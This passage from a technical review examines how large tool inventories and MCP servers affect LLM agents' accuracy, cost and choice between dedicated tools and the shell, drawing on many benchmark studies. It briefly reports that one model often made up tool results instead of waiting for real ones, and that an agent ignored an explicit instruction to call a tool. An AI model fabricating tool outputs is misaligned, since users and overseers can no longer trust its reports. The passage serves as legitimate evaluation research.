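| Alibaba network tools, Qwen models | about 1,380 | 72,000 |

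The earlier estimate based on GitHub's figures, 250 to 500 tokens per tool, falls between the second and third rows. Benchmark functions use few tokens because they do simple things and have few parameters. Alibaba's system turns each operation of an existing web API into one tool and generates the tool's schema from the operation's parameters.

The number of tokens used in tool selection depends on the model as well as the tools. For a set of 60 network tools, each round of selection used about 27,000 tokens with GPT-5.2 and 93,000 with Claude Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to tokenization. OpenAI's special syntax for tool definitions may also save tokens. A task with ten rounds of tool selection cost an estimated $0.09 with GPT-5.2 and $1 with Opus. Long tool lists also take longer to process. With 120 tools, Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to produce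 a call.

A server's developers can limit these problems by leaving out some of the API's operations. Mastouri and colleagues count more than 600 operations in GitHub's API and 51 tools in its official MCP server.

### Competing options, longer context and less room

A longer tool list gives the model more options to compare, lengthens the context, and leaves less room for the task. These effects need different fixes, but the tests described so far mostly change all three at once.

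A longer context can lower accuracy even when no tools are added. Another part of LongFuncEval gave models the result of a single tool call and asked questions about its contents. When the result grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 74% to 35%, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 64%. The longer results also contained more records to search through, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length. With about 741 tools in the prompt, BitAgent-8B scored from 12% to 57% on the simplest requests, depending on where the right tool appeared in the list. The number of tools was the same each time, so much of this model's difficulty must come from reading a long prompt.

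The effect of competing options is harder to isolate. An experiment could compare 100 tools with short definitions to 25 with long ones, at the same total length, but none of these teams ran one. Results from ToolBottleneckBench suggest the effect may be small. In pairs of attempts where neither list size led to a truncated answer, going from 8 to 128 tools lowered the score by only 1.5 points. That drop includes the effect of the extra length as well as the extra options, but the attempts that avoided truncation may have been easier.

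Lack of context space matters most to a coding agent, and tests of tool choice are bad at detecting it. The 60 network tools take up nearly half of Opus 4.5's 200,000-token context before the agent opens a file. The rest has to hold source code, test output and the session history. A test that asks for one call in answer to a short request needs little of that space, so a model could score perfectly on it and still run short halfway through a bug fix.

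Results from ToolBottleneckBench, whose tasks take several steps, suggest that keeping unneeded tools in view throughout a task hurts performance further. In the main runs, the harness removed the unneeded tools as soon as the model had successfully called a correct one. When the full list stayed in view, the loss grew from 12.3 to 17.5 points.

### How errors compound over a task

Small changes in per-call accuracy matter more when a task needs many calls. If the model gets each call right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all *n* calls must be right, the chance of success is *pⁿ*. Over 20 calls, lowering accuracy from 98% to 95% reduces the chance of success from 67% to 36%.

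Real agents usually do better than this because they can see what happened and try again. If the agent on ticket 412 searches the documentation library when it meant to search the tracker, it sees irrelevant results and calls the other tool, losing one turn. If the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance that a step ends well is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With 95% accuracy and four out of five errors repaired, this comes to 99% per step and 82% over 20 steps.

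Some errors are much harder to repair. An agent can't take back a notification sent to a whole team, and it may never notice that it queried the wrong database if the answer looks plausible. How much recovery helps therefore depends on what the tools do. A coding agent has an advantage because most of its calls read files or make changes it can undo, and it can run tests to check whether the fix worked.

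Errors also aren't independent. ToolBottleneckBench includes tasks that need at least 2, 6 or 14 calls, and models completed 91.2%, 87.5% and 85.0% of them, respectively. If the failures at 2 calls had come from independent errors, success at 14 would have been about 52%. Recovering from errors can't be the main reason for the difference, because the harness allowed only two calls more than the minimum. The added calls were easy, as each record pointed to the next one, so most failures probably came from other parts of the task. With 30 calls, success dropped to zero, but nearly all of those attempts used up their total budget of 128,000 tokens, so that result is weak evidence of how well models choose tools over long tasks.

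### Is there a limit at 20 or 40 tools?

Advice to developers often gives a maximum number of tools. Pilarinos lists 40 for Cursor, 50 for Claude Code, about 120 for Claude and 128 for OpenAI's API, and presents them as limits on which vendors "have converged". But the Claude Code figure is a claim about output quality, while 40 and 128 are the caps described earlier. The figure of 20 comes from OpenAI's "soft suggestion". In *Proposal for an MCP-RAG System in Cursor IDE*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user argued that accuracy could suffer even within the cap of 40, and suggested using Gan and Sun's method to preselect tools.

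The experiments don't agree on any such number:

| Study | Models | Tools in the list | Distractors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kate and colleagues | Nine, from 2024 and early 2025 | 49 to 741 | Random | Clear losses at 417 and 741, smallest for GPT-4o |
| Gan and Sun, stress test | qwen-max-0125 | 1 to 11,100 | Random, from a public registry | Over 90% below position 30, mostly failures past 100 |
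| Sengupta and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 | 10 to 128, or to about 50 for Qwen3 | Random | Roughly level |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.6-plus | 15 to 640 | Other tools in ToolBench | From 92.4% to 78.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | 21 configurations from 2026 | 8 to 128 | Near-copies | 12.3 points lost, mostly through truncated answers |

Only Gan and Sun's stress test shows a change near 40 tools, and it is the hardest of the five to interpret. In LongFuncEval, every model scored best with at least 49 tools, and several of those scores were above 90%. Performance may have dropped somewhat between one tool and 49, which that experiment couldn't detect, but these models clearly weren't failing at 40 tools, and GPT-4.1 was still steady at 128.

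A fixed limit on the number of tools also doesn't account for the size of their definitions. Forty tools like those in LongFuncEval take about 6,500 tokens, while forty of Alibaba's network tools take about 55,000 in a Qwen model, so the same limit would make little sense for both lists.

The agent working on ticket 412 has 52 tools, which is within the range where recent models lost little performance if they had enough space to answer and could tell the tools apart. This is mildly encouraging, but none of the five studies varied the number of tools while an agent fixed bugs in a repository. The programmer would learn more from running a few of their own past tickets twice, once with the servers connected and once without.

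## How do agents perform on benchmarks built from MCP servers?

A model can pick the right tool from a long list and still fail to complete the task. Since the summer of 2025, several research teams have built benchmarks from MCP servers to test whole tasks. The agent gets working tools, such as those for GitHub or Google Maps, and usually needs several calls to complete a task. In most of these benchmarks, the score depends on the final answer or the final state of the files, so a wrong call doesn't lower the score if the agent recovers from it.

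A larger inventory lowered most models' scores, sometimes by a lot. But extra tools gave some agents another way to finish a task, and agents operating a desktop computer generally did better with MCP tools than without them. One project tested bug fixing with hundreds of irrelevant tools connected. That test is closer to what the agent working on ticket 412 faces than any of the tool-count experiments are.

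### What the benchmarks contain

*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) connected models to 11 servers with 133 tools. Its 231 tasks include planning routes, analysing share prices and managing GitHub repositories. Programs check the results, and more than half of them look up the correct answer during the test, because answers such as share prices and air fares can change after the task is written.

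GPT-5 solved 43.72% of the tasks, Grok-4 33.33% and Claude Sonnet 4 29.44%. The scores are low partly because tasks were replaced if models could easily do them without the servers or could solve them consistently within five tries. The 43.72% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-5 would have completed ordinary requests. Cursor's agent, a commercial coding harness, did no better than ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

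Writing a program to check each task takes a lot of work, and LiveMCPBench instead uses a language model as the judge. Luo and colleagues object that such a judge lacks live data and may favour a particular style of answer. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods. A model compares written answers with a reference answer, which a script updates if the facts change over time, and other scripts check any changes to files.

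MCP-Bench scores tasks from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Its tasks are designed around the available tools, which Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) consider less realistic than starting from an open-ended problem. Their benchmark, *OSWorld-MCP*, adds 158 tools to an existing set of desktop tasks. General AgentBench, introduced in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), combines tasks from seven existing benchmarks, including MCP-Bench. For *MCPToolBench++*, Fan, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected more than 4,000 servers from public marketplaces, but their test set uses only 87 tools.

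| Benchmark | Servers and tools | Tools in the context | Check on the result | Best score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | 11 servers, 133 tools | Those of the servers chosen for the task | Programs | 43.72% (GPT-5) |
| MCPVerse | 65 servers, 552 tools | Only the servers needed, over 220 tools, or all 552 | Language model for written answers, scripts for file changes | 68.1%, 62.4% and 44.2% in the three modes |
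| MCPToolBench++ | 87 tools in 6 categories | Up to 32 per category | Match with a reference call, then a judge model for the output | 29% to 89%, depending on the category |
| OSWorld-MCP | 158 tools | A retrieved subset for the current application | Task completion on a working desktop | 49.5% (Agent-S2.5) |
| General AgentBench | 35 servers, 301 tools | All 301 | The original benchmarks' own checks | 47.1% on average (GPT-5) |

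These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably do better. The comparisons between settings are more useful than the scores themselves because they show how the same model's performance changes when its tool inventory changes.

### When more tools helped, and when they didn't

MCPVerse has 250 tasks and three modes. In Oracle mode, the agent gets only the servers that the task's author considered necessary. Standard mode combines the necessary servers from every task, for a total of 32 servers and over 220 tools, whose definitions take about 44,000 tokens. Max-Scale mode adds 33 servers that none of the tasks needs, which brings the total to 65 servers and the definitions to between 140,000 and 147,000 tokens.

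Nine models used their normal call format in both of the smaller modes:

| Model | Oracle | Standard | Max-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56.6% | 52.1% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 56.4% | 49.9% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 45.3% | No reliable result |
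| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.1% | 37.7% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.8% | 32.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.7% | 18.9% | Not tested |

Six of the nine models did worse in Standard mode, by 3 to 15 points. Lei and colleagues count three models as improving, but Sonnet gained only a tenth of a point, so only Qwen3-235B-2507 and GLM-4.5 improved meaningfully. Sonnet then lost 18 points and Qwen3-235B-2507 lost 22 when the team connected all 65 servers in Max-Scale mode. The paper also gives a Max-Scale score for Gemini, but this is probably a copying error, because it matches GPT-4o's Standard score in every column, including the breakdown by difficulty.

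Lei and colleagues use an example to explain how a model can do better with 220 tools than with exactly the ones it needs. In Oracle mode, which provides only the needed tools, Sonnet tried to open some data with the intended tool, passed text where the tool required true or false, got an authorisation error and gave up. In Standard mode, which provides all 220, it made the same mistake but then switched to a general tool for fetching web content and finished the task.

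One example can't show how often this happens, but the scores by difficulty fit the explanation. Qwen3-235B-2507 gained 1.4 points on the shortest tasks and 16.8 on the longest. GLM-4.5 lost 3.5 points on the shortest and gained 13.6 on the longest. A model has more chances to get stuck on a long task, so an alternative tool is more likely to be useful. The gains may also partly reflect the design of Oracle mode, which guarantees one working route but leaves few options to a model that can't follow it.

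Limited context could explain Sonnet's losses in Max-Scale mode, since the tool definitions filled more than two thirds of its 200,000-token context before the agent did anything. Qwen3-235B-2507 had a million-token context and lost slightly more, so a lack of space can't be the main reason for its drop. The length of the prompt or the number of tools could have caused it, but this comparison can't separate the two.

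### Why GPT-5's score collapsed in MCPVerse

GPT-5 had the best score in Oracle mode, 68.1%, but solved only 23.4% of the tasks in Standard mode, which had 220 tools. Kimi-K2 fell from 59.4% to 16.3%. The larger inventory may not explain all of these drops, because the call format also changed. Both models' APIs allowed at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues put the tool definitions into a custom system prompt and asked for calls in a custom format.

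The custom format alone didn't lower GPT-5's score. In Oracle mode, GPT-5 scored 68.3% with the custom format and 68.1% with its native one. The number of tools alone probably isn't the explanation either. As the inventory grew, Qwen3-235B-2507's score rose from 44.8% to 53.2% with native calls but fell from 49.7% to 38.0% with the custom format.

An unfamiliar call format can therefore hurt performance with hundreds of tools even when it does no harm with a few. Experiments that change only the format, or only the number of tools, would not reveal this. Sonnet, however, had trouble even with a few tools. With the custom format, it scored 35.6% in Oracle mode and 15.1% in Standard mode, and it often made up tool results instead of waiting for real ones.

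### Bug fixing with 301 tools connected

General AgentBench is more relevant to coding agents because it includes 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench. Li and colleagues tested ten models on each source benchmark separately, with tools for that kind of task. They then connected all 301 tools from 35 servers and ran the same tasks again. A model fixing a bug now had medical calculators, NASA data, unit conversion and airline bookings alongside tools for running shell commands and reading and writing files.

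The team averaged three runs per setting. The table shows each score with separate tools and then with the shared inventory:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0 → 54.0 | 45.6 → 45.0 | 96.1 → 72.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 → 56.0 | 31.2 → 25.0 | 82.3 → 69.0 |
| GPT-5 | 40.0 → 36.0 | 48.8 → 41.3 | 95.9 → 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0 → 26.0 | 27.5 → 27.5 | 81.6 → 67.2 |
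| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.0 → 14.0 | 37.5 → 20.0 | 81.4 → 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.0 → 31.8 | 30.6 → 22.2 | 68.3 → 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 → 14.0 | 25.0 → 8.8 | 68.4 → 62.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.0 → 20.4 | 40.1 → 23.8 | 74.7 → 66.1 |
| Qwen3-Next | 20.0 → 18.0 | 23.7 → 8.8 | 76.1 → 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0 → 12.0 | 18.1 → 6.3 | 67.3 → 63.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the average score across the ten models fell from 31.7 to 28.2. Each of the 50 problems is worth two points, so most of the changes for individual models are too small to mean much. Still, nine of the ten models did worse and none did better, which would be unlikely if the extra tools made no difference.

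The loss is larger on Terminal-Bench, where the average score fell from 32.8 to 22.9. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing, while DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS-120B lost nearly two thirds of their scores. How much irrelevant tools hurt a coding agent seems to depend heavily on the model.

A model that keeps its coding score when given many extra tools can still do worse on other tasks. The team also used 75 questions that require finding numbers in long documents and calculating with them, but no tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose coding score had not dropped, fell from 61.3% to 24.0% on these questions when given 301 tools it didn't need. GPT-5 stayed at 64.0%.

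GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 96 on MCP-Bench with its own tools, so the benchmark could no longer separate the strongest models in that setting. With the shared inventory, it separated them again, but the ranking changed and GPT-5 fell from second place to last. A high score with a benchmark's own servers is evidently a weak guide to how a model will do when a user has connected other servers.

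As in MCPVerse, some models benefited from tools not intended for the task. Sonnet 4.5's scores on two sets of web-search tasks rose from 16.2 to 23.1 and from 45.0 to 56.9. Li and colleagues traced such gains to tools from other parts of the inventory. In one case, an agent looking for a language model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts them, used the site's own search tool and found details that ordinary web searches had missed.

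### Confusion between tools or a longer prompt

To find the cause of the losses, Li and colleagues counted how often Gemini 2.5 Flash called tools from outside a task's own domain. These made up about 5% of its calls on SWE-bench Verified, 9% on Terminal-Bench and 8% on MCP-Bench, but about 40% on customer-service tasks and 50% on WebVoyager, a set of web-browsing tasks. They conclude that irrelevant tools misled the model on the customer-service and browsing tasks, while the longer prompt was the more plausible cause of the losses on coding tasks.

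That conclusion about code is little more than a guess, because another test in the same paper is evidence against it. The team shortened the tool descriptions and removed tools that no successful attempt had used, which cut the definitions from 42,000 to 24,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose only from 34.8% to 35.5%. If prompt length were the main problem, cutting the definitions by over 40% should have helped more. But the team ran this test on customer-service and MCP-Bench tasks, not on code, and 24,000 tokens of definitions is still a lot.

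The share of calls to outside tools isn't an error rate either. Sonnet 4.5 improved at web search partly by using such tools, so some of those calls were good choices. The shared setting also uses one general-purpose system prompt for every kind of task, and the change of prompt could explain part of the losses. Performance on code usually fell when the inventory grew, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

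### Tools for desktop agents

OSWorld-MCP starts with an agent that has no MCP tools and operates a desktop by clicking and typing, whereas most comparisons start with an agent that already has the tools it needs. Jia and colleagues then gave the desktop agent tools for seven applications, including LibreOffice and Visual Studio Code. With one tool call, the agent can install an editor extension, which otherwise takes at least four actions on the screen.

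All six models, and an agent system called Agent-S2.5, solved more tasks overall with the tools. With a limit of 15 steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from solving 7.4% of tasks to 20.5%, and OpenAI's o3 went from 8.3% to 20.4%. Models that were already good at using the screen gained less. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 30.2% to 35.3% with a limit of 15 steps, and from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50.

These gains may be larger than a user would see. The team had o3 write code to solve tasks in the benchmark, then turned the successful code into 72 candidate tools. Reviewers removed the tools that suited only a single task, but the rest could still fit these tasks unusually well. A coding agent would also gain less, because its shell already lets it do many things without clicking.

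The models may have chosen between tools and the screen better than the paper suggests. Jia and colleagues describe tool use as low because the best "tool invocation rate" was only 36.3%, for Sonnet with 50 steps. That rate counts a task only if the agent solved it and either used a tool where one would help or avoided tools where none would, so it can't be higher than the share of tasks solved, which was 43.3%. Sonnet therefore made the choice that the reviewers considered right in about five out of six of the tasks it solved.

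A retriever normally gave the agent only the tools selected for the application in use. When the team removed the retriever and showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its score fell from 24.9% to 18.0% on the tasks where tools should help, and from 20.5% to 15.5% overall. The model also became less likely to use a tool successfully. Its overall score was still twice what it achieved with no tools.

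The exact size of the loss is uncertain. In a further test, the team kept the retriever but listed the tool descriptions in random rather than alphabetical order. Gemini's score on tasks where tools should not help rose from 9.9% to 18.0%. Either the order matters a great deal even for these tasks, or scores vary a lot from run to run. A five-point difference is hard to interpret because the score changed by about eight points when only the order changed.

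Retrieval had mixed effects in MCPVerse, where the agent described the servers it wanted and a search program connected the five closest matches. Qwen3-235B-2507 improved from 31.6% with all 65 servers in the context to 39.4% with retrieval, while Sonnet dropped from 44.2% to 40.3%. With retrieval, both scored far lower than in Standard mode. Retrieval was easier in OSWorld-MCP because the application in use already indicates which tools are relevant, whereas the agent in MCPVerse had to guess what it would need before it began.

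### Why a correct call can still fail

Fan and colleagues separately measured whether a model's call matched a reference call and whether running the call returned the expected result. Most benchmarks combine these two measures. The gap between the scores depends strongly on the kind of tool. Qwen3-Coder matched the reference in 91% of file-system questions and got the expected result in 87%. For browser tools, it matched the reference in 89% of questions but got the expected result in only 29%.

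According to the error logs, some browser calls failed because the browser wasn't installed, and others because the agent tried to save a screenshot in a folder that didn't exist. Map tools rejected coordinates outside the valid range. Search tools returned errors from the service behind them, or nothing at all. Both the model's mistakes, such as invalid coordinates, and setup faults it couldn't have prevented, such as a missing browser, lower the score. A low score on an MCP benchmark therefore doesn't measure only the model's judgement.

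Some tools are also less reliable than others that do the same job. On search questions, Kimi-K2 matched the reference in 73.2% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 72.8%. When Fan and colleagues ran the calls, Kimi-K2 got the expected result in 36.8% of cases and Claude in 62.0%. Claude had more often picked a Google search tool that failed less often than the alternatives. A tool's description rarely includes its failure rate, so an agent may have to learn it by calling the tool.

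A tool call can differ from the reference call and still be correct. Fan and colleagues saw some models plan a route with a single call that took two addresses, while others first converted the addresses to coordinates, and both approaches can work. This is a good reason to judge the final result, as MCP-Universe and MCPVerse do, although doing so makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

Luo and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty in MCP-Universe to unfamiliar tools. Agents often didn't know exactly which parameters a server expected or how its tools would behave. They also struggled as results from earlier steps accumulated in the context. Sonnet's authorisation error in MCPVerse is an example of the first problem. Sonnet understood the task and chose the intended tool, but failed because one argument had the wrong type.

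### How much of this involves editing code

Only a small part of these benchmarks resembles the work on ticket 412. In MCP-Universe, 33 of the 231 tasks involve managing repositories through GitHub's server, such as setting up a project, tracking issues or integrating code. MCPVerse includes shell commands, databases and office files, but its task categories don't include software development. MCPToolBench++ has 241 questions about file-system tools, but they test tool calls rather than finished changes to a program. OSWorld-MCP includes Visual Studio Code as one of several desktop applications.

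General AgentBench is the exception, with 130 coding and terminal tasks out of 496. Only 50 of them involve fixing a bug in a real repository, so the evidence here on how a large tool inventory affects bug fixing is limited to those 50 problems and ten models from 2025.

Most of the 301 tools are also as easy to ignore during a bug fix as random distractors, unlike the overlapping servers in the ticket 412 example. Sonnet 4.5 lost only one point on SWE-bench Verified, which is a good sign for agents with many irrelevant tools. It is much weaker evidence that agents will do well with overlapping tools, or on tasks where they must read a ticket on one server before changing the code.

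## Do coding agents use the connected tools or fall back on the shell?

Adding hundreds of irrelevant tools lowered Sonnet 4.5's bug-fixing score by only a point, but an agent may still pass over the right tool in its context and finish the job with a more familiar one. Researchers have to read the log of tool calls to detect this, because an agent that never calls the connected server can still submit a working fix and pass a benchmark that checks only the final result.

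In several experiments from 2026, coding agents often skipped connected tools, though how often they did so ranged from never to always depending on the kind of task. It is much less clear that skipping them does harm.

### An instruction that the agent often ignored

CodeCompass is an MCP server that shows an agent which files in a Python project depend on each other. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) connected it to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 and set 30 tasks in a small blogging application. In the prompt, Paipuru explicitly told the agent to call the server's tool on the main file and read every file the tool returned before editing anything.

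The agent never called the tool in 51 of 88 trials (58%). In those trials it read or edited an average of 80.2% of the files that the task required, compared with 99.5% in the trials where it used the tool. These averages are not success rates, because an agent can read or edit every required file and still write broken code.

The gap between 80.2% and 99.5% is also a poor measure of what the tool contributes, because the agent used it on some kinds of task and not on others:

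| How the agent can find the required files | Trials that used the tool | Files opened, server connected | Files opened, no server |
|---|---|---|---|
| By searching for words in the task | 6 of 27 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| By following chains of imports | 0 of 30 | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Through hidden dependencies | 31 of 31 | 99.4% | 76.2% |

The third group accounts for 31 of the 37 trials that used the tool and none of the trials that didn't. Comparing trials that used the tool with those that didn't therefore mostly compares different tasks. Only the first group contains both kinds of trial. Its published averages imply that the agent opened about 100% of the files in the six trials that used the tool and 86% in the 21 that didn't, but those six trials could come from as few as two tasks.

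The third row is a fairer comparison because it covers the same ten tasks with and without the server. One task adds a logging parameter to the `BaseRepository` class. The change also affects `database.py`, which creates the repositories but shares no words with the request. Without the server, the agent searched the repositories folder and never opened that file, whereas a single call to CodeCompass listed it first. The 23-point gain is probably real, though some of it may come from the instruction to read every related file, which the agent without the server didn't receive.

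The prompt's wording made some difference. In an earlier round of the hidden-dependency tasks, the agent called the tool in 30 of 35 trials (86%). Paipuru then put a mandatory checklist at the end of the prompt, and the agent called the tool every time. This change can't explain the contrast with the other two groups, because 86% was already far above their 22% and zero. But the overall figure of 58% depends on the prompt as well as the mix of tasks, so it shouldn't serve as a general rate at which agents ignore MCP tools.

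Paipuru suggests that the agent skips the tool when ordinary searching works well enough that an extra call isn't worth making. That is plausible for the first group but less convincing for the second, where the agent missed nearly a quarter of the required files. No trial in that group used the tool, which was designed to find such files, so whether it would have helped is unknown.

### What agents did with GitHub's server attached

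In CodeCompass, the agent mostly had Claude Code's own search and file tools to fall back on. An agent's choice between an MCP server and the shell is easier to see with GitHub, which has both an official server and a command-line program, `gh`, for the same operations.

Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, gave agents a single task on GitHub: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. They used seven harnesses and five models, and checked the results by inspecting the repository instead of relying on the agent's report.

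The finding about ignored tools comes from a companion experiment on a public repository. The team connected GitHub's server in 21 runs and confirmed each time that the connection worked. Six runs used only the server's tools, six used both the server and the shell, six used only the shell, and three called no tools at all. The paper also lists four runs that sent requests directly to GitHub's web API. These four must overlap with the other groups, which already add up to 21.

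Twelve of the 21 runs used the server at least once, including six that relied on it entirely. Mixing the server and the shell is often reasonable, since an agent might read an issue through the server and edit the file through the shell. The nine runs that never used the server are therefore a better measure of neglect than the 15 that didn't rely on it entirely. Naming the intended interface in the prompt made no material difference.

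Making `gh` unusable worked better. For the main experiment, the team used a private repository and gave the server a credential that the agent's shell didn't have, so any attempt to use `gh` would fail visibly. Of the 17 runs with the server connected and a usable log, 11 used only the server's tools, four combined them with something else, and two still never called the server.

If an agent with MCP tools does the work in the shell instead, a cost comparison between MCP and the command line will wrongly count that work as a cost of using MCP.

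### Equal numbers of failures at different prices

Neither the server nor the command line was clearly more reliable on this task. With the two interfaces separated, three of 19 runs failed with each. When the team repeated the configurations that used locally hosted models, 25 of 29 runs succeeded with each interface.

In this sample, failures cost more with the MCP server than with the command line. At the models' public list prices, they cost $0.41 with the server, or 12.9% of spending on those runs, compared with $0.06, or 2.2%, with the command line. Two of the three server failures involved Codex with hosted OpenAI models, while the command-line failures involved the two cheapest models in the study.

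Six failed runs are too few to establish that MCP makes failure expensive. The wasted share for MCP was above 40% when it included one costly run that had originally failed because the team misconfigured a credential. Correcting that configuration cut the share by more than two thirds.

The equal failure counts also depend on the smallest model, which has 27 billion parameters. Without it, the MCP server runs failed three times in 14 and the command-line runs failed once. But the team chose to separate out this model after seeing which runs had failed. In the repeated runs, all the MCP failures with the larger models came from one combination of harness and model.

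Alier Forment and colleagues couldn't determine whether successful runs use more tokens with an MCP server or with the command line. In 13 direct comparisons, the server used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Identical runs typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so most of these differences could be noise. Token use depended more on the harness. With no MCP server connected, the median successful run used 14,660 tokens in pi, a minimal harness, and 410,797 in Claude Code.

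These results come from one short task, and most configurations with hosted models ran only once. GitHub also favours the shell because `gh` is mature and widely documented. The results support the claim that an agent can do routine GitHub work without MCP, but we can't infer from them how well it would do with a service that has no comparable command-line program.

### Adding tools that duplicate the shell

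Agents don't always prefer the shell. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from ToolBottleneckBench, compared six sets of tools that gave agents roughly the same abilities. Three models each attempted 65 real bug reports ten times with each set, 11,700 attempts in total. The baseline set had only a shell. Another added separate tools for searching code, viewing part of a file, replacing text and creating a file, all of which a shell can do.

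The agents used these extra tools often and throughout their attempts, even though the shell was still available. They returned to the shell mainly near the end, to run tests. They fixed a similar share of bugs across all six sets, but their behaviour changed in other ways.

With the file tools, the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, became more consistent, and its chance of solving the same bug five times in a row rose from 4.6% to 10.6%. It averaged 1.64 broken edits per attempt with only the shell and 0.19 with the file tools. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom made such errors even with only the shell, and their consistency rose by less than two percentage points.

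The same tools made the stronger models more expensive to run. Kimi and Sonnet tend to combine several operations in one shell command, and separate tools split that work into more steps. Because every step resends the context, their input tokens rose by about 20%. Qwen's fell by 32%, because it had combined fewer operations in the shell and wasted less effort on errors with the new tools. A tool set that replaced the shell with Python instead cut Sonnet's average from 80 steps to 55.

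Agents used the more unusual tools less. They called a tool for searching code with plain-language queries mainly at the start of an attempt, and most attempts with a tool for recording hypotheses either ignored it or recorded just one hypothesis. The search tool helped agents find relevant files, raising Sonnet's coverage of them from 57.8% to 64.3%, but the share of bugs Sonnet fixed changed little. This is a reason for caution about CodeCompass, because Paipuru measured which files the agent opened but not whether its code worked.

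Evidence from newer models comes from Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, who tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with a code host, an issue tracker, a chat service and file storage, and APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law. The researchers gave each model a shell, either alone or with 60 dedicated tools in the first benchmark and 20 in the second:

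| Benchmark and model | Score, shell only | Score, shell and tools | Shell calls per task, shell only | Shell calls per task, shell and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 67.2% | 11 | 6 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 66.3% | 14 | 6 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 48.5% | 47.2% | 8 | 3 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 45.5% | 7 | 3 |

The call counts are medians for tasks in which the model used the shell at least once. They fell by 45% to 63% once dedicated tools were available, so the models clearly used those tools. But their scores didn't improve, and the tools raised Opus's token use on TheAgentCompany from 264,000 to 569,000 per task, so ignoring them would have saved money without lowering quality.

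Mak and colleagues also tested the tools without a shell, and scores on TheAgentCompany fell to about 45%. This comparison puts dedicated tools at a disadvantage because the set had no tool for running arbitrary code, which many software tasks require.

### Why an agent might prefer the shell

The simplest argument for the shell is that models already know common command-line tools, and these tools use few tokens. The developer Simon Willison (2025) recommends GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, over its MCP server because "every frontier LLM knows how to use that tool already". `gh` uses almost no tokens, whereas the server, by an estimate he cites, added 93 tools and took up 55,000 of the roughly 176,000 tokens that a coding agent had available at the time.

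The cost argument has weakened since then because many products now load definitions only when the agent needs them, but this doesn't affect the familiarity argument. Pretraining data includes manuals, tutorials and decades of questions about Unix commands, while the schema of a particular server appears much less often. If familiarity matters a great deal, small models should find MCP especially hard. In the main runs by Alier Forment and colleagues, however, the 27-billion-parameter model completed the task with GitHub's server in all five harnesses that support MCP, and both of its failures were with the command line. One model on one task is weak evidence, but it counts against this explanation.

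Willison also reports good results with command-line tools he wrote himself, which no model can have seen in pretraining. The agent runs the program with `--help` and reads the instructions. A model may therefore be good at learning unfamiliar command-line programs.

Agents may also fall back on familiar tools out of habit from later training. An agent that practised with a shell and a few file tools has been rewarded for using them first, and the experiments with reordered tools showed that memorised routines can be persistent. Habit fits the CodeCompass result better than pretraining does, because the agent fell back largely on Claude Code's built-in tools, whose schemas are no more likely than an MCP server's to appear in old Unix manuals. Training can also shift the preference, as in the OpenForgeRL project, where reinforcement learning moved calls from the shell to dedicated tools.

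Or the agent may be right to use the shell. The results from Mak and colleagues support this for office work, where adding dedicated tools to a shell raised costs without raising scores. On GitHub, the shell works equally well. Using the shell in these cases is a failure only if the agent ought to use a tool just because someone connected it.

These explanations overlap, since a familiar command is more likely to work the first time and so uses fewer resources. Much of the shell use on GitHub is probably a sensible choice. In the CodeCompass import-chain tasks, the agent's behavior looks more like habit, because it kept using its usual search while missing files. None of the experiments tests these explanations directly.

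### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A researcher could connect GitHub's MCP server and also install `gh` under an invented name, with the same functions and help text. If the agent used the server more often than it did with the original name, its knowledge of `gh` must have been a reason it chose the shell. If it read the help text and kept using the shell, a general preference for the shell would be the more likely cause.

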